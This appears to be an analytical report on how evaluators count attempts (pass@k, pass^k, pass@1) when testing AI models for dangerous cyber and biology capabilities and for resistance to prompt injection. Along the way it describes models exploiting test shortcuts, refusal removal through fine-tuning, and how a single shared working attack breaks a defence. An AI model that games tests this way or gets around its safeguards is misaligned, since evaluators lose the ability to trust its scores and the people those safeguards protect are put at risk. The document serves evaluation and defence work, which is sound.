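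Irregular concluded that Astra could "consistently find and exploit high-impact vulnerabilities" across a range of targets. Astra solved 86 challenges on FrontierCyber, Irregular's test on real software and hardware, which is good evidence of breadth but doesn't show how often it would succeed again on the same target. Astra is still weak at stealth. Its average success rate on Irregular's evasion challenges was 52%, so an operation that required five different evasions of similar difficulty would have about a 4% chance of succeeding.

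Readers can calculate pass^k directly when testers publish the result of every attempt. For example, Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack in three of ten attempts, so its estimated pass^2 is 7% and its estimated pass^3 is below 1%.

GPT-6.2 Astra later succeeded in all 12 of its runs on the institute's hardest range, so its estimated pass^10 there is 100%. But 12 successes are compatible with a true success rate of 78%, which would give the model an 8% chance of succeeding ten times in a row. Testers would need about 300 successes without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at least 99%. Those runs would cost about $50,000 at the model's median of $168 per run.

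### Counting in tests of safeguards

In tests of safeguards, the defence fails if any attack succeeds. OpenAI's "worst-case defender success rate" is therefore a pass^n score for the defence, where n is the number of attacks it has to withstand.

This score can't be interpreted without the number of attempts, n. In September, OpenAI plotted the score against n for Astra. Its written description of the same measure for GPT-5.4 in March gave no value for n.

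OpenAI also published two other kinds of score for Astra's resistance to prompt injection (hidden instructions in material the model reads). In the company's own test, the defence's average success rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell by a factor of 18. If every attempt were equally likely to break through, the chance of withstanding 100 attempts would have risen from 2% to 81%.

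The security company Gray Swan counted differently, estimating the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. That chance was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. Astra's figure corresponds to an average failure rate per attempt of 0.6% to 8.5%, depending on how unevenly the failures were spread. Comparing the 8.5% directly with the 0.21% failure rate in OpenAI's test would greatly exaggerate the difference, because the number of attempts explains part of it.

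*DUMA-Bench* (2026), a security test for AI agents, reports both the average attack success rate and pass^k over repeated trials. This seems to be the closest security testing has come to adopting pass^k, but the benchmark measures how well agents resist attacks, and its main score is still the average.

Even pass^n can understate the danger if attackers share what works. Suppose one attack in 500 always succeeds and the others never do. If testers treat each attack as a separate task and repeat it n times, the defender's pass^n is 99.8% for any n. But an attacker who learns of the successful attack can succeed every time. Testers can expose this problem by also reporting the success rate of the most effective attack, measured on fresh attempts.

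## Choosing a convention for a worst-case question

A developer with a worst-case question may want to rule out a dangerous ability or to show that a model has it. Ruling it out calls for generous counting, such as giving credit for one success in many attempts, because a model that still fails probably lacks the ability. A high score under a generous rule may come from luck or a flaw in the test, so showing that the model has the ability calls for strict counting.

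Some results neither rule out an ability nor show that it is dependable. For example, GPT-5.4 solved five of the 11 scenarios on CyScenarioBench, but its average success rate was only 11%.

OpenAI could not rule out the High level for that model in cybersecurity, but did rule it out in AI self-improvement, partly on a pass@1 score. One of the tests has 20 problems from OpenAI's own research, each of which had delayed a major project by at least a day. The best model in the comparison scored 8.33%. If all the problems were equally hard, 12 attempts would raise that score to 65%, so a low pass@1 is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Pass@1 is easier to defend here than in hacking, because researchers may need hours to learn that a diagnosis is wrong, and they gain little from extra answers they can't check.

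### The case for many attempts and the case for one

The main argument for counting many attempts is that attackers retry, as Anthropic argued when it chose 30 attempts. Attackers can also automate the retries with a short program.

Another argument is that missing a danger is usually worse than raising a false alarm. If it is 19 times as bad, raising the alarm is the better choice whenever the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 1/(1+19), or 5%. A developer in that position should prefer a score that errs on the high side.

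Supporters of single attempts can reply that false alarms also do harm. Defenders use the same hacking skills to find and patch flaws, and unnecessary restrictions keep them from using the model for this work. An alarm that every new model sets off also stops being informative. Testers who want to be cautious can keep pass@1 and lower the threshold, for example from 50% to 10%.

But a lower threshold can't distinguish a model that always solves the same tenth of the tasks from one that solves each task on a tenth of its attempts. Both would average 10% on single attempts, but pass@30 would be 10% for the first and 96% for the second.

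The argument for single-attempt scores is that they show what an ordinary user gets, take longer to reach the maximum, and count fewer flukes as successes. Someone who prefers many attempts would answer that a worst-case question isn't about ordinary users, that testers can write harder tasks when the old ones become too easy, and that they can catch flukes by reading the transcripts. The second answer is the weakest, because harder tasks take time and money to build. Google DeepMind had to commission a second set of hacking challenges from an outside company because it expected the first to become too easy for models.

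Testers rarely have to choose between pass@k and pass@1, since one batch of attempts gives both scores. Pass@k is the better guide to whether a model needs further investigation, while pass@1 better shows what it can do reliably. Neither score should determine a threshold decision alone. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), which draws on discussions among leading AI developers, recommends basing these decisions on several evaluations and other evidence.

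### What zero successes leave open

Even a large k does not give an upper bound on what a model can do. If a model's success rate on a task is p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1−p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest success rate that is still plausible after n failures:

95% upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The last column of the table assumes that the model's true success rate equals this limit.

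| Attempts, all failed | Upper limit on the success rate | Chance of a success in 100 further attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 16 | 17% | over 99.9% |
| 75 | 3.9% | 98% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |

The first and fourth rows are the ends of the range Google DeepMind has used. If a model fails 200 times in testing, an attacker with 100 attempts could still be more likely than not to succeed.

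Even if all the testers' attempts fail, an attacker who makes the same number of attempts could have a 95% chance of success, however large that number is. To show with 95% confidence that the attacker's chance is at most 5%, the testers need about 58 times as many attempts as the attacker, and all of them must fail. If the attacker makes ten attempts, the testers need more than 580 at a single task.

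When a model fails every attempt at several tasks, pooling the attempts gives a tighter upper limit on its average success rate, but not on its rate for each task. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of Google DeepMind's 13 simulated attacks. If it had 75 attempts at each, its average success rate was probably below 0.3%, but its rate on any one of them could have been as high as 3.9%. If the 13 were a random sample of similar attacks, the model might still be able to complete up to 21% of the others. Extra attempts at the same 13 would not lower that figure, so the testers would need more tasks.

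Testing an attack in stages can give a much tighter upper limit on the model's success rate. Suppose an attack has two stages, and testers start the second from a prepared position where the first has already succeeded. If the model fails all 59 attempts at each stage, the limit is just under 5% for each stage and about 0.25% for the whole attack, the latter with at least 90% confidence. Establishing the same limit with complete attacks would take more than 900 attempts, all of them failures. The method works only if the prepared position is as good as any the model would reach by itself.

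Users make far more attempts than any tester. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, will produce one a day on average. A test with 200 queries would almost certainly find none. For dangerous capabilities, only attempts by people who want to cause harm count, but these can still far outnumber the attempts in a test. If 10,000 such people each make 20 attempts at something that works once in 100,000 tries, they will succeed twice on average.

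### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate risks that are too rare to appear in a test. A model that refuses a harmful request may still have a small chance of answering it on another try. Most of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest chance, so the method predicts how high that chance will be in a much larger collection of requests:

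1. Estimate the probability p of a harmful answer for each of, say, 1,000 test requests.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest scores.
3. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of their rarity (from one request in 100 to one in 1,000).
4. Extend the line to a greater rarity, such as one request in 100,000, and convert the score back to a probability.

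Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a probability of 0.01%, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 0.1%. A line through these two points predicts 0.6% for the riskiest in 10,000 and 2% for the riskiest in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to predict for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Overestimates are the safer error, but a factor of ten is a wide margin. With a forecast of 2%, the true value could be anywhere from 0.2% to 20%.

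Most of these trials measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller trial, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time.

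The method assumes that future requests resemble the test requests and that attackers don't adapt to the model's answers. Jones and colleagues also checked it only for increases of up to a thousandfold in the number of queries, far less than the increase from a test to billions of queries. The beta-binomial method for predicting pass@k has a similar limit. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* checks its forecasts against 10,000 recorded attempts per problem, so the data can't show how well it handles success rates below one in 10,000.

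Long hacking tasks would make this kind of forecasting expensive. Making 100 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks would cost $150,000 at the $1.50 per attempt that Anthropic paid on CyberGym, and $16.8 million at $168 per run, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest range.

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to match the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They altered the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They then weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model is to write it, relative to the unsafe version. Suppose half of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to write each of them. The estimated rate of harmful answers for the original is then 0.5/5,000, or 0.01%. A direct sample of 500 answers from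 the original would most likely include no harmful ones.

This method requires access to the model's weights, which developers have but most outside testers don't. It is also less clear how testers could apply the method to capabilities. Making a model more willing to answer is fairly easy, but they would need a version that is much better at a hard hacking task and still behaves like the original.

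Repeating one prompt can also greatly understate the success of an attacker who rephrases after each refusal. When Angell and colleagues reworded a request to one model for ways to spread xenophobia, without trying to trick it, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from 0.02% to 45%. Testers should therefore vary the prompts across their attempts, or test several prompts separately.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour using only a model's answers. The method breaks a rare event into more common steps. If 10% of prompts pass a first level of severity, 10% of those pass a second and 10% of those pass a third, the probability of passing the third level is 0.1%. The software searches for prompts that reach the next level near those that reached the last one, and needed as few as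 200 queries. The paper tests the method on excessively long and repetitive answers rather than dangerous ones. The probabilities apply only to the artificial prompts that the method generates, so they don't estimate how often real users would see the behaviour.

OpenAI instead removes identifying details from real past conversations, has the new model rewrite the last reply and measures how often the new reply breaks a rule. In six of nine categories of disallowed content, this predicted the rate after release better than deliberately difficult prompts did, according to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.4 would violate its harassment policy in about 466 of every million replies. Eshra and colleagues note that the method becomes imprecise for much rarer events. Past conversations also can't include dangerous uses that people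 will think of only once a more capable model exists.

### What more attempts cannot draw out

OpenAI calls its capability results for GPT-5.4 a "lower bound". It warns that different prompts, more training, longer attempts or other supporting software could bring out behaviour that its tests did not. An attacker with access to any of these could beat a pass@k score in k attempts or fewer.

How Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss shows how much this can matter. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least $1 million. They removed the model's refusals, added web search, and trained it for biology on specialised data, including laboratory protocols that another model had inserted errors into.

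The original model scored zero on one set of written questions about creating biological threats because it always refused. After the training, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. Pass@k on the original model would not have revealed this ability, since a model that always refuses scores zero for any k. The trained model still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols.

The same approach achieved little in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag tasks, but its score on the professional tasks rose slightly, within the margin of error. No version completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too soon.

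They also estimated how far retries alone could take the model, using this formula:

pass@k = 1 − (1−p)^(k^α)

An α below 1 makes each extra attempt less useful than the one before. The fitted curve reached 75% on the professional tasks after 367 attempts. That number is uncertain, because the formula always approaches 100% as k grows. If the model can never solve some tasks, and these make up more than a quarter of the total, it will not reach 75% with any number of attempts.

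This study's results are also a lower bound. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used limited training data and basic agent software, and had no examples of real unknown flaws. For a worst-case claim, testers should remove refusals and try several set-ups before they spend their budget on a larger k.

### How extra attempts inflate a score

Extra attempts also give a model more chances to succeed without the skill the test is supposed to measure. If the answer is a three-digit code, 200 random guesses have an 18% chance of including it. If a model finds a shortcut in 2% of attempts, it has a 78% chance of finding it at least once in 75 attempts.

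For example, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 challenges, but used shortcuts in two of them. Google DeepMind's experts read the transcripts and concluded that the model could probably have solved both in the intended way, so the company counted them "on the side of caution". Without them, the score would have been nine out of 12.

Including the two was reasonable for an alert, which was meant to avoid missing a danger. If the company had wanted to prove that Gemini 3 Pro had the intended skills, nine would have been the safer number. Whether a shortcut matters also depends on where it comes from. A password that the testers left in a file by accident wouldn't exist in a real attack, but an unplanned flaw in real software could be as useful to an attacker as the intended one.

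Memorised solutions cause a similar problem. The Frontier Model Forum warns that models may solve some capture-the-flag tasks because published solutions were in their training data. With more attempts, a model has more chances to recall one. A model with web access can also look up the solution. Wallace and colleagues blocked websites with solutions to their tasks and any page that contained the hidden string. They saw no cheating through the browser.

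Grading errors also add up over repeated attempts. Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests and used another language model to judge them. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when sampled once per request, and to 74% when sampled 10,000 times. But if the judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests that the model always handled safely. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes, so errors may account for part of the increase.

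Testers can limit these problems by reading the transcripts of successful attempts before giving credit. Under an any-success rule, this need not take long, because they can stop at the first genuine success on each task. Tasks that the model solved only once or twice deserve the most attention, since one false success can change the result.

### Matching the score to the threat

The right convention depends on how easily the attacker can retry, whether they can recognise a success and whether one failure would end the attack. In this table, k is the number of attempts the attacker could make. Testers should make at least twice that many attempts if they can.

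| Threat | Cost of a retry | Success visible? | Reliability needed? | Convention and k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in software on the attacker's own machines | A few dollars | Yes | No | Pass@k, with k = budget ÷ cost per attempt |
| Breaking into one monitored network | Risk of detection | Yes | Partly | Pass@k, with k no higher than 1 ÷ chance of detecting a failure |
| Attacking many companies once each | A few dollars | Yes | No | Pass@1, multiplied by the number of targets |
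| Staying hidden for months | Exposure | Not always | Yes | Pass^k, with k = number of risky actions |
| A laboratory step whose failure is obvious | Days or weeks | Yes | No | Pass@k, with k of 2 to 4 |
| A laboratory step whose failure shows only at the end | Months | No | Yes | Pass@1 |
| AI research with a measurable result | Computing time | Yes | No | Best-of-n, with n = budget ÷ cost per run |

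Suppose testers want to know whether a criminal group could use a model to break into a company through an unknown flaw in software that the group can also install itself. If the group would spend $1,000 on finding the flaw, and each attempt costs $20, including checking whether it worked, then k is 50. The testers make 100 attempts at each of 20 tasks. The model succeeds 20 times on each of four tasks, once on each of another four, and never on the other 12. Its pass@1 is 4.2%, and its pass@50 is 30%.

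The group then has to use the attack on the company's live network. If it has a 75% chance of succeeding there before being detected, its overall chance is 30% × 75%, or about 23%. If the developer's alert threshold is 20%, the model exceeds it, even though its pass@1 is far below 20%.

The testers should now read the transcripts of the four tasks that the model solved once. If two of those successes relied on mistakes in the test, pass@50 falls to 25% and the overall chance to 19%, just under the threshold. The developer still couldn't rule out the danger, because on each of the 12 unsolved tasks, 100 failures are compatible with a 78% chance of success within 50 attempts.

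To test whether a model could help a novice rescue a failed step in a biology laboratory, testers describe 30 failed experiments to it, collect ten independent written answers for each, and have experts grade them. All ten answers are correct for ten of the experiments, four are correct for another ten, and none are correct for the rest. Pass@1 is 47% and pass@3 is 61%.

Pass@3 is the right score if the novice can see at once whether a remedy worked and has time for three tries. If the novice would find out only at the end of the project that a remedy had failed, the right score is pass@1.

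Human experts have to be scored under the same convention as the model. If experts gave one answer per problem and scored 50%, the model's single-attempt score of 47% is slightly lower than theirs. Comparing its 61% with their 50% would give the model three tries and the experts one. Even a fair comparison with experts can't show how much a novice gains from the model, because some novices would have found the remedy without it.
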